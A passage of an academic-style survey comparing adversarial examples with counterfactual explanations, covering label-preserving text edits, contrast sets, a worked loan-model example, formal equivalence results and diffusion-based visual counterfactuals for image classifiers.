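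The objection succeeds against requiring that the altered text be grammatical, that the changes go unnoticed, and that the meaning be fully preserved. Researchers still need to check the label, because a spam message that no longer conveys its advertisement is useless to the spammer.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that awkward wording can defeat an attack's purpose, since people may distrust a phishing email that reads as if a computer had altered it. Participants in their study suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. But the researchers accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker. Suspicion may not matter at all, for example, if the attacker only wants to get an insult past a moderation filter.

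### Changing the label on purpose

Small edits that change the correct label can test whether a model responds to important changes, but not whether it is unaffected by harmless ones. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed collections of such edits, called contrast sets, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts make small changes to existing test items, usually altering the correct label, and record the new label.

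Changing "hardly memorable" to "highly memorable" would produce a pair of texts with opposite correct labels. A model that labels both versions negative has missed a real change, as with an invariance-based example. Counting a pair as correct only when both labels are right exposes this error, because a model that never changes its answer gets one version right but fails every pair.

Wang and colleagues included some handwritten tests of this kind in AdvGLUE. One pairs "Is Alfred Kennedy an analyst?" with "Is Alfred Kennedy becoming an analyst?" The questions have different meanings, but the researchers' screening models classified them as equivalent.

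Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied the idea to training in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. People rewrote reviews to reverse the sentiment while changing as little else as possible, and the model trained on both versions. If "horror" appears in both versions, it no longer helps predict the label, so the model has to rely on the words that changed.

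The edits in contrast examples can look just like those of an attack, but somebody has recorded the label that fits the edited text. In Mozes and colleagues' study, 42% of successful edits lost their original sentiment, and these could serve as contrast examples once people had relabelled them.

### Language models as writers and checkers

Language models can now make both kinds of edit. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) used them in *EST-PRM* to test process reward models. These models score each step of a worked solution, and developers use the scores to train other models. The researchers built a contrast set by having Llama 3 write solutions to mathematics problems, then insert a plausible error into the middle of some correct ones. People reviewed 200 of the altered solutions. The style had not changed in 98% of them, and every one that passed the review gave a wrong answer because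 of the inserted error.

A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another can replace similarity scores for filtering edits that should keep the meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues used such a model for medical questions, where "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score. They produced ten rewordings of each of 200 multiple-choice questions and kept a rewording only if the model judged that it followed from the original and the original followed from it.

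A rewording must follow from the original, and the original must follow from the rewording. "The patient has chest pain" follows from "the patient has severe chest pain", but not the other way round, so a rewording that drops "severe" fails. A second language model then judged the remaining rewordings, and a clinician audited them. The researchers used these questions to compare 16 open models and found that medical training did not consistently make answers more stable.

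As with pictures, an automatic checker is less reliable when an attack can search for its mistakes. The grammar checker in Morris and colleagues' stricter attack had this problem. Chiang and Lee noticed that the attack often produced wrong verb forms, so they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form and ran the same checker. It reported an average of 0.97 errors. An attack that tries many substitutions and keeps whatever passes will tend to select errors its filter misses, and the same would apply if the filter were a language model. Testers should therefore evaluate the final results with a different checker from the one used in the attack.

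### An audit of reasoning, and answers in free text

Shihab and colleagues also made changes meant to preserve a solution's correctness. They added redundant steps, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly". Three experts then checked 500 altered solutions without knowing which change had been made or how the reward models had scored each solution, and decided each case by majority vote.

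| Change | Final answer kept | Reasoning still valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added steps | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

The two middle columns differ because a solution can reach the right answer by reasoning that no longer makes sense. A reward model that scores steps should give such a solution a lower score, so testing only the final answer would count some correct judgements as failures. The problem is greatest for reordering, which also weakened the link between scores and correctness more than any other change for Math-Shepherd, one of the five reward models. The researchers excluded solutions that the audit found invalid, but the audit covered only 500 of the original 5,000 and could not identify invalid solutions among the rest.

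Although the solutions are free text, each is still labelled either correct or incorrect. Shihab and colleagues used a program to extract each final answer and compare it algebraically with the official one, so that ½ and 0.5 count as equal. Extraction failed for 2.4% of the solutions, and people labelled those by hand. The medical questions are multiple choice, so two models' answers can also be compared without interpreting their prose.

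Many tasks have no such short answer. If a user asks for advice or a summary, several different replies may be acceptable, and the label becomes the set of replies a competent reader would accept. To test whether an edit preserved that label, a tester can write down before the attack what a good reply must contain and avoid, then ask people who see only the edited request whether those requirements still fit. Two-way entailment is a useful first filter, but it is stricter than necessary. For example, deleting a patient's hair colour fails the entailment test even though it doesn't affect the diagnosis.

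The model's replies need a separate check. Two replies can give the same advice even if every sentence differs, and a single "not" can reverse the advice. Counting changed words is therefore an unreliable way to compare replies, just as it is for the attacker's inputs.

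## Whether an example that fools a model can explain it

When a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know what would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that the model treats differently, such as the same application with a higher income. Someone who wants to cheat the bank is looking for the same kind of input, so both can use the same search.

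### The shared search

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the problem as

minimise over x′: d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y*)

Here x is the original input, x′ is a candidate replacement, and f(x′) is the model's answer to it. The distance d measures how much the input has changed, d′ measures how far the model's answer is from the desired answer y*, and λ sets the weight given to d′. If λ is small, the search stays close to x and may never change the answer. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) therefore raise λ in steps until the answer is close enough to y*.

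The PGD attack works within a fixed perturbation budget, while the shared search looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a fixed answer. Neither method uses the current label, so the search can end at an input that the model gets right or wrong.

### A loan that depends on income and pets

Freiesleben gives the example of an applicant who gets a loan by inventing two pets. Suppose the bank's model calculates

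score = 0.8 × income + 0.2 × pets − 3

with income in units of 10,000, and approves any score of 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one pet scores 2.4 + 0.2 − 3 = −0.4, so the model refuses. Another 5,000 of income would add 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and two more pets would add 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Either change brings approval.

The distance d determines which one the search finds. If d adds up the changes, the extra income counts as 0.5 and the pets as 2, so the search returns the income. An attacker might count each pet as only 0.1, because the bank doesn't check pets. The pets then count as 0.2 in total, and the search returns them instead. Under the ℓ2 norm, the nearest approved application has 4,706 more income and 0.12 more pets, which helps neither person.

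The model's approval doesn't settle whether the bank should grant the loan. If the bank should lend to people who can afford the repayments, there are several possibilities:

| Before the change | Change | Right decision afterwards | The model's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't afford the loan | Earns 5,000 more, which is enough | Grant | Correct |
| Can't afford the loan | Earns 5,000 more, which is not enough | Refuse | Error |
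| Can't afford the loan | Acquires or invents two pets | Refuse | Error |
| Could afford the loan all along | Acquires or invents two pets | Grant | Correct |

Only the income change can alter the right decision, and only if the applicant really earns the money. An application built to produce either error is an adversarial example. In the last row, the original refusal was wrong, and an irrelevant change happens to correct it. All four rows describe the model accurately, since it would approve an application with the figures in each row.

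They are less reliable as advice. Freiesleben points out that a raise takes time, and by then the applicant may be five years older, or the bank may be using a different model.

### Same search, different meaning

Wachter and colleagues took their idea of explanation from philosophy. If someone would stop believing p once q was false, then q explains why they believe p, even if the belief is unreasonable. In their example, someone thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. By the same reasoning, "you would have got the loan with two more pets" properly explains the bank's decision.

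Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but had two reservations about using one as an explanation. Attacks usually change many variables slightly, while people more easily understand a large change to a few. Altered images also seem to lie just outside the space of real images, and an explanation should describe something that could happen. They thought researchers would have to describe the space of real images better before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images.

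Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that adversarial examples can't be separated from counterfactual explanations by whether people can see the change or whether the altered input could really occur. Some attacks change a single pixel, which people can see, and still explain nothing. Others work on printed pictures photographed with a cheap camera, so the altered images can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent but differ in what the input's numbers mean. For example, applicants know what income is, so an explanation that mentions it is more informative than one about the redness of a single pixel in a picture of a building.

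They suggest explaining image classifiers through units inside the network. For example, the network might have answered "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. At the time, researchers had found few units with such a clear meaning. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

In the loan example, everyone understands "two more pets", but the change can still trick the bank. The meaning of the inputs affects whether a person can follow a counterfactual, but it doesn't determine whether the model's new answer is wrong, and this account leaves that out.

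### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben says the main difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. He rejects distinctions based on purpose, such as the idea that attackers hide changes and explainers display them, because the same input could then be an attack for one person and an explanation for another.

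In his main argument, he imagines a digit classifier that always gives the correct label. For a handwritten 3, the search might return a similar-looking 9, which the classifier labels correctly. The 9 is a counterfactual, but nothing can fool this classifier, so it has no adversarial examples. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore can't be the same concept.

This argument is sound if an error is an answer that differs from the current label, not the original one. Browne and Swift's formula requires only that the answer change, so the 9 satisfies it. But they also describe adversarial examples as inputs that a network misclassifies, and the 9 doesn't fit that description. They have shown that the searches are equivalent, but not that everything the searches return is an adversarial example.

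The argument needs only one correct answer from the classifier, such as approval for an applicant whose raise has made the loan affordable, so the classifier doesn't have to be perfect.

However, Freiesleben's definition requires the model's answer to change, so it misses invariance-based examples, in which the model is wrong because its answer stays the same.

He also explains why the search often finds model errors with images but less often with tables. The training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a different answer therefore probably lies in a region where the model has seen no examples and its answers are unreliable. A table with a few columns has less unexplored space, and its variables depend on each other in simpler ways. Searches on tables also tend to change only a few variables, which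 helps preserve those dependencies.

### How close an explanation must be

Freiesleben's other, less important criterion is closeness to the original input. A counterfactual must be the nearest input with a different answer, while an adversarial example only has to lie within a chosen distance ε. An attacker may prefer a larger change because it is more likely to work on other models.

An explanation that includes more changes than necessary can mislead. In the loan model, an applicant with 5,000 more income and one more pet would score 0.2 and be approved. An applicant told this might think the extra pet was necessary, although the extra income alone would have been enough. Freiesleben makes the same point with an explanation that includes a change of gender, which makes gender look like a cause of the decision even though changing it has no effect.

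But requiring a counterfactual to be the nearest input is too strict. If the distance adds up the changes, the two-pet application doesn't qualify because the income change is smaller, even though a regulator would want to know that pets can determine a loan decision. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may involve something they cannot change.

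A weaker rule, that every changed variable must be necessary for the new answer, would be enough to exclude the misleading case. The income change and the two-pet change each satisfy this rule, but their combination does not. Freiesleben himself allows that an input slightly further away may still be a relevant explanation.

### Separating them by size

A rival account uses the size of the change to separate explanations from adversarial examples. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) search for counterfactuals while training a model. Each search starts from a training example and moves towards another class. When the model's probability for that class passes a threshold, they count the result as a finished explanation. They also save the most heavily changed point at which every feature has moved by less than ε, treat it as an adversarial example, and train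 the model to give it the original label.

Altmeyer and colleagues say that this follows the original idea that an attack is an imperceptible change, but departs from Freiesleben's criterion. As a definition, it has two problems. The saved point need not have fooled the model, because the definition only limits the size of the change. A small change can also alter the correct label, as when a slight raise makes a loan affordable. Training on that point would then teach the model to refuse an applicant it should approve.

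The method can still improve training. Across nine datasets, counterfactuals for the resulting models were on average 15.6% closer to real examples of the target class than those for ordinarily trained models. The improvement was 59% on one artificial dataset, but it was not significant on another or on census data. The models also became more resistant to attacks. When some features, such as age, had to stay fixed, the average size of the change needed fell by 18.5%, although it rose on two datasets. These results support using small changes in training, whether or not each one is an adversarial example.

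### When the searches return the same input

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when an attack and an explanation method find exactly the same input. They assume that the model's score is linear, f(x) = w · x + b, at least near the original input. They compare Wachter and colleagues' search with two attacks: DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route to a different answer, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. With the ℓ2 norm, the changes are:

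| Method | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | m / (μ + ‖w‖²) · w |
| DeepFool | −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w |
| Carlini–Wagner | c · w |

Here m is the target score minus the current score. The number μ is the weight on distance, so lowering μ has the same effect as raising λ in the shared formula. The number c is the attack's weight on changing the answer. All three methods move the input in the direction w and differ only in how far they move it. They move it the same distance if the target score is 0, μ shrinks towards 0, and c equals m / ‖w‖².

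For the loan model, w is (0.8, 0.2), ‖w‖² is 0.68 and m is 0.4. Each method multiplies w by 0.4 / 0.68, or about 0.59, which gives the 4,706 of income and 0.12 of a pet found earlier. If μ is 0.17 instead, the counterfactual search stops at a score of −0.08, just short of approval.

The paper gives a different condition, μ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), because its appendix mistakenly drops a factor of 1/μ. For the loan model, this condition would make μ about −2.1, so the search would reward distance. The solution the methods share is still correct.

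Pawelczyk and colleagues also limit how far apart the results can be when these conditions do not hold. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the distance between the two changed inputs is at most

‖ (m/μ) · (I − wwᵀ / (μ + ‖w‖²)) − c · I ‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. The bound for DeepFool replaces c with −f(x) / ‖w‖². Both can be very loose. In the loan example with μ = 0.17 and c = 0.59, the Carlini–Wagner bound is about 1.46, but the two results are only 0.10 apart. As μ shrinks, the results move together while the bound grows without limit. The researchers found no violations in tests on three datasets, which is unsurprising for such a loose bound.

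They found a similar match between C-CHVAE, which produces explanations, and NAE, which produces attacks. Both methods search through an image or data generator, and they solve the same problem if they use the same generator and no feature has to stay fixed. If changing the generator's input by 1 changes its output by at most L, the two results are at most L × (r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the methods searched.

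The researchers then ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings using data on income and bail decisions. Average rank correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods of the same type, and between 0.63 and 0.86 for a gradient-based method and one that used a generator. The type of search therefore mattered more than whether the method was designed for attack or explanation.

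Two choices in the comparison made agreement more likely. The methods could change every feature, including ones a real applicant cannot alter, and all used the ℓ2 norm instead of a distance that favours changing few features. The researchers also didn't check whether the new answers were correct, so the study can't show how many of the shared results were errors.

### Reasons for an answer and ways to reverse it

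Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a connection between the two that doesn't depend on linear scores. They define an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the model's answer, whatever the other features are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. A counterexample is a set that meets the same conditions for a different answer.

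Take a bank that approves a loan if the applicant has a job and also has either savings or a guarantor. There are two explanations for approval and two counterexamples, and each explanation conflicts with each counterexample on at least one feature:

| | No job | No savings and no guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| **Job and savings** | Conflict over job | Conflict over savings |
| **Job and guarantor** | Conflict over job | Conflict over guarantor |

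An explanation and a counterexample have to conflict. Otherwise some applicant could match both, and the model would have to approve and refuse the same application.

We can therefore calculate one list from the other. To reverse the decision for an applicant who has all three, we must remove at least one item from each explanation. The smallest ways to do this are to remove the job, or to remove both the savings and the guarantor. Mathematicians call these minimal hitting sets, because each contains a member of every set on the other list. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives a simpler case, in which it takes all three feature values together to guarantee the answer. Changing any one of them can then change the answer.

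The connection also holds for attacks of limited size. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that if changing a particular set of features can reverse the answer, there is an adversarial example whose ℓ0 size is the number of features in the set. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) extends the duality to explanations that only have to hold within a chosen distance of the input.

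In this research, an adversarial example is any nearby input that gets a different answer, and the proofs don't involve the correct label. This matters in Ignatiev and colleagues' own experiment, in which they trained a network to tell 5s from 6s in pictures made of only black and white pixels. In one picture of a 5, they let only a patch of 20 pixels change, chosen because it should be crucial for telling the digits apart. If any of the 20 pixels was black, the network was guaranteed to answer "5", so it answered "6" only when all 20 were white.

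The researchers call the altered digit an adversarial example, but they didn't ask anyone to read it. Whitening a patch that separates a 5 from a 6 may well produce a real 6, in which case the network was right. Either way, the experiment explains the network's behaviour, at least for changes within the patch. Larger problems are harder because the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features.

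### When the label changed and the model followed

If a model and people give a changed input the same new label, the input is not a successful attack, but it may still be a good explanation. Freiesleben describes a postal service that wants to know how its classifier tells 5s from 6s. Counterfactual pictures show that the classifier relies on the line at the lower left. A person would look at the same line, so the service has some evidence that the classifier has learned the right feature.

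An example that fools a model is only some evidence of how the model decides, because the change a person notices may not be why the model changed its answer. A perturbation can add a visible line and also alter faint patterns elsewhere in the picture. Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture in an attack on face recognition. A developer can check by applying each change separately. If the faint change alone reverses the answer, the visible line is a misleading explanation.

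One counterfactual also shows only one way to change the model's answer. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant to the decision. Another counterfactual for the same person might change their race.

### When the label stayed the same

If the model's answer changed but the label a human would assign did not, the new answer is an error, but the example still accurately shows how the model behaves. The altered panda image that a network classified as a gibbon shows exactly which pixel values would have produced "gibbon". However, a person looking at it sees another panda and learns almost nothing about why the network's answer changed.

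Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such changes often alter features that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function g that turns an input x into a number, and let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · g(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, if a faint pattern were one step brighter in every cat picture and one step darker in every dog picture, it would predict the label perfectly, but an attacker allowed to make changes of up to eight steps could reverse it.

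To show that real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network answers "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered picture "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

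They chose the new class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always turning dogs into cats.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The fixed rule gives the stronger evidence, because a network that learned from the visible shapes would label real dogs as cats. To do well, the new network had to learn from the perturbations, so they must contain information that a network can use to recognize real cats.

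Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. An explanation that hides these features would be easier to understand, but it would leave out part of what the model uses. They think developers have to change training so that models rely on features people can use too.

#### Replies and later work

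Other researchers soon qualified this account. Goh found that the pictures with random labels still contain a little robust information about their new class, so not all of the 63.3% accuracy comes from non-robust features. The pictures labelled by a fixed rule avoid this problem. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not fool other networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

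*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", which result from blind spots in one set of trained weights. This matters for explanation because a bug may disappear when the developer retrains the model, while a non-robust feature in the data will probably cause similar errors in the next model. Testing the same altered picture on several independently trained networks can help a developer tell which of the two they have found.

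*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary image features, because a network can't learn good general representations of images from them alone. This doesn't invalidate the relabelling experiment, but it suggests that "useful" in that experiment means useful for a particular kind of training.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* found recognisable shapes in perturbations averaged over several networks, which challenges the idea that people can't understand such perturbations at all. Averaging helps because noise peculiar to each network tends to cancel out, while anything the networks share remains. With 100 networks and independent noise, the noise would shrink to a tenth of its original size.

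The average is easier to understand, but it is a less faithful explanation of any single network. The noise it removes may be part of why a particular network changed its answer. The average is better evidence of what networks trained on similar data have in common.

#### Errors that people can understand

When people understand the inputs, an example that keeps its label can be the most informative kind. Wachter and colleagues describe a classifier whose counterfactuals changed the race of black people but not of white people. Changing someone's recorded race doesn't change their ability, so an answer that depends on it is hard to defend. The counterfactual gives the person grounds to challenge the decision, although it doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination.

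The counterfactual with two extra pets likewise shows a developer that the model uses an irrelevant variable, which the developer should remove, but the same counterfactual shows an applicant how to get a loan without being able to repay it. Freiesleben notes that explanations can reveal enough about a model to help people deceive it, so the bank should fix the model before giving applicants that explanation.

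## Making image changes that people can read as explanations

A search for the nearest image that a classifier labels differently often returns the original plus faint noise, as with the panda, and a viewer learns almost nothing from it. A readable explanation has to change something a person can see and name, such as the mouth in a portrait labeled "not smiling".

### Following the gradients of a robust model

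One remedy is to run the same search on an adversarially trained classifier. The developer picks a target class and, as in PGD, changes the image step by step along the gradient that raises the classifier's score for that class. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), this gives the picture meaningful features of the target class. The idea that robust models have more readable gradients goes back to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran applied this idea in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They used one robust classifier per dataset, with no separate image generator, to create new pictures, fill in missing regions and turn one kind of object into another. Gaziv and colleagues found that people often see the new class too.

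Making a model more robust doesn't always make its gradients more readable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared models' gradients with the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of the data. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell.

The main drawback is that the developer usually wants to explain a classifier already in use, and such classifiers are seldom robust. A robust replacement may rely on different features, and its gradients explain only the replacement.

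### Searching with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Starting from pure noise, it removes a little at a time until a realistic picture remains. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, guide this process with the classifier they want to explain:

1. Add noise to the original picture until it is halfway along the model's 200-step scale. The coarse layout survives, but the fine detail does not.
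2. Estimate what the noisy picture would look like without noise, and give the estimate to the classifier, which has learned only from clean photographs.
3. Compute two directions, one that raises the probability of the target class and one that brings the picture closer to the original. Scale both to length one and weight them by 0.1 and 0.15.
4. Remove a little noise while nudging the picture in the combined direction. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

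With an ordinary classifier, this still produced hardly any visible change. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second, robust classifier and turn its gradient until it lies within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. If the two gradients start further apart than that, the new direction is

u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w ≈ 0.87v + 0.5w

Here v is the ordinary classifier's gradient, and w is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to v, both scaled to length one. Since u is less than 90 degrees from v, a small enough step along u raises the ordinary classifier's score. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) repeated the search without this projection and concluded that the projection prevents the search from producing mere adversarial examples.

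### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, do without the robust classifier. Their method, ACE, uses a diffusion model as a filter in front of the ordinary one:

1. Add a little noise to the picture and let the diffusion model remove it. This wipes out faint, fine-grained patterns but keeps visible shapes.
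2. Give the filtered picture to the classifier. Use PGD to change the unfiltered picture so that the filtered version moves towards the target class, with a penalty for moving away from the original.
3. After 50 rounds, mark the areas that differ most from the original.
4. Restore the original picture everywhere else, and let the diffusion model blend the edges.

The filter removes noise that would fool the classifier directly, so such noise is of little use to this attack. The last two steps are necessary because the filter also makes irrelevant changes. For example, it may alter the hairstyle while the attack is adding a smile.

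ACE changed the classifier's answer at least 95% of the time on portraits and traffic scenes. On three pairs of ImageNet animals, such as cheetahs and cougars, its success rate ranged from 47% to 97%, depending on the pair and the distance measure.

### A smile detector that relies on the wrong cue

Jeanneret and colleagues used ACE to look for faults in a smile detector trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Many of the edits that changed the detector's output to "smiling" involved high cheekbones or red cheeks. When the researchers tested a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, the detector classified the person as smiling. Red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. For an age classifier, the edits suggested that frowning would change "young" to "old", and it did for the one person they photographed.

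These photographs are better evidence than the edited portraits, since they contain no calculated noise that could have changed the answer. But they show very few people, so they don't establish how often the classifiers make these mistakes.

Researchers can test explanations more cleanly by planting a cue themselves. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a smile detector trained on portraits with a watermark in one corner. The watermark was usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others, and the detector learned to use it. Suppose this detector correctly labels an unsmiling face with a faint watermark. Three kinds of edit could change its answer to "smiling":

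| Edit | Label from people | What a viewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole picture | Not smiling | Almost nothing |
| The mouth now smiles | Smiling | The detector may respond to the mouth |
| The watermark is bolder | Not smiling | The detector may rely on the watermark |

Delzer and Bender call the mouth edit a true counterfactual explanation and the watermark edit a false one. These names can mislead, because either edit can be accurate evidence of how the detector behaves. The mouth edit changes the correct label. The watermark edit changes only the cue, so the portrait with the bolder watermark is a valid adversarial example. It is also the more useful explanation for a developer, because the mouth edit cannot rule out that the detector also uses the watermark.

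Edits that change only the cue can help repair the detector. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each training picture until the detector's answer changes. A person, or a reliable model in their place, then labels the result. If the label is the same as before, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with that label. This adds many unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, which were rare before, so the watermark becomes a poorer guide to the label. CFKD discards edits that changed the label, because smiling faces with bold watermarks are already common. Adversarial training also gives altered pictures their original labels, but without checking that those labels still apply.

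### What the newer methods repair

ACE sometimes changes features that have nothing to do with the target class. For example, it could add dark patches to women's chins when making them look older. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, attribute these patches to the correlation between beards and age in pictures of men. Their method, CECAS, splits the classifier's internal representation into causal factors, which determine the label, and spurious factors, which only tend to accompany it. It penalises the attack for changing the spurious factors.

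The resulting portraits look cleaner, but the penalty can hide the cue a developer needs to find. If the classifier uses a shadow on the chin as a sign of age, the dark patch is a correct explanation. As Qiao and colleagues increased the penalty, fewer edits changed the classifier's answer, and they conclude that many of the earlier successes had depended on spurious shortcuts. CECAS is therefore better for showing someone a sensible way to get a different answer than for finding faults in the classifier.

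A realistic picture can still be an adversarial example, because classifiers also make small, isolated errors among realistic pictures. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). SCE trains a copy of the classifier whose output varies more smoothly, then follows the copy's gradients until the original classifier's output changes class. This makes the search less likely to stop at an isolated error. SCE also blocks features it has already changed, so the next explanation must change a different one. For a detector of blond hair, some edits changed the hair colour and others made the face look more male or female, which suggests that the detector also used the person's sex.

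Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed *FiRe* to make image edits faster and more precise. Most diffusion methods work through a series of noise levels. At high noise an edit can spread across the whole picture, and at low noise the picture can change only a little. FiRe keeps the picture at one level, a mixture of 60% picture and 40% noise, and updates it up to 15 times. A network predicts the clean picture in a single step, a mask confines the edit to the areas that most affect the classifier, and the search stops once the target class reaches a probability of 85%. FiRe made 1,000 explanations in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest recent method in the comparison.

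*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-VCE, a method that builds named concepts such as "smiling" into the image generator. The user switches a concept on or off and the generator redraws the relevant part of the picture, so it is clear which concept the edit was meant to change.

Three of these studies report comparable measurements on portraits. The flip rate is the share of pictures for which the classifier's answer changes to the target. sFID compares the overall statistics of edited and real pictures, and lower is better. Each cell lists the new method's result first and an earlier rival's second. L-DVCE is a version of Augustin and colleagues' method that edits a compressed form of the picture.

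| Methods | Flip rate | Closeness (lower is closer) | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CECAS, ACE | 97.9%, 77.5% | LPIPS distance: 0.033, 0.035 | 26.6, 38.2 |
| FiRe, ACE | 99.9%, 95.0% | Facial attributes changed: 1.22, 1.56 | 17.9, 20.2 |
| C-VCE, L-DVCE | 97.9%, 99.8% | Pixel distance: 0.016, 0.023 | 11.4, 11.7 |

The figures are comparable only within a row. The first two rows both use the task of smiles in CelebA-HQ, but ACE has a flip rate of 77.5% in one study and 95.0% in the other, so differences in set-up can matter as much as differences between methods.

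### Whether the edit comes from the classifier or the generator

A generator trained on faces can draw a convincing smile without any information from the classifier. The edited portrait might then show the features the generator has learned to link with smiling, while something else in the picture changed the classifier's output. This is possible even when the pictures look realistic and the flip rate is high.

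Augustin and colleagues try to prevent it by using a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that everything specific to the target class has to come from the classifier. But their projection brings in a robust classifier that has also learned the classes. In one example, they altered a picture of a ladybird so that an ordinary classifier, Swin-TF, would label it a weevil. The picture hardly changed without the projection and gained visible weevil features with it, but Swin-TF gave "weevil" a probability of 99% in both cases. Swin-TF may use those features, but they evidently weren't necessary to change its prediction.

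A generator can also suppress an edit that the classifier would recognise. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a rare combination in the training data. A classifier detected a beard in 74.8% of L-DVCE's edited pictures but in only 1.3% of C-VCE's. They present this as a sign that C-VCE respects the correlations in the data. But C-VCE fails here as an explanation of the classifier, because it would almost never reveal that the classifier recognises beards on many of the edited women.

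#### Testing the edits on a copy of the classifier

Bender and colleagues check for accidental flips by training a second network, from a different random starting point, to imitate the classifier. They count how many of the successful edits also change this copy's prediction, because an edit that exploits a quirk in one set of weights should usually fail on the copy.

They report this share separately from the flip rate. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempted pictures for which an edit worked on both networks. DiME and FastDiME are earlier diffusion methods, and every classifier in the table is a ResNet-18.

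| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 97% | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| Blond hair | 41% | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| Smiling, with a planted copyright tag | 19% | 11% | 9% | 94% |
| Tumours, with the hospital as a cue | 16% | 41% | 47% | 53% |

On the task with the planted tag, DiME changed the classifier's answer for 88.5% of pictures, but only 12.4% of those edits also worked on the copy. SCE did best on three of the four tasks and worst on ordinary smiles, where it changed fewer answers than the other methods. The test probably favours SCE because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the researchers test it on another.

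Passing the test doesn't prove that the visible part of the edit mattered, since non-robust features can also carry over from one network to another.

#### Testing whether the edits help to fix a fault

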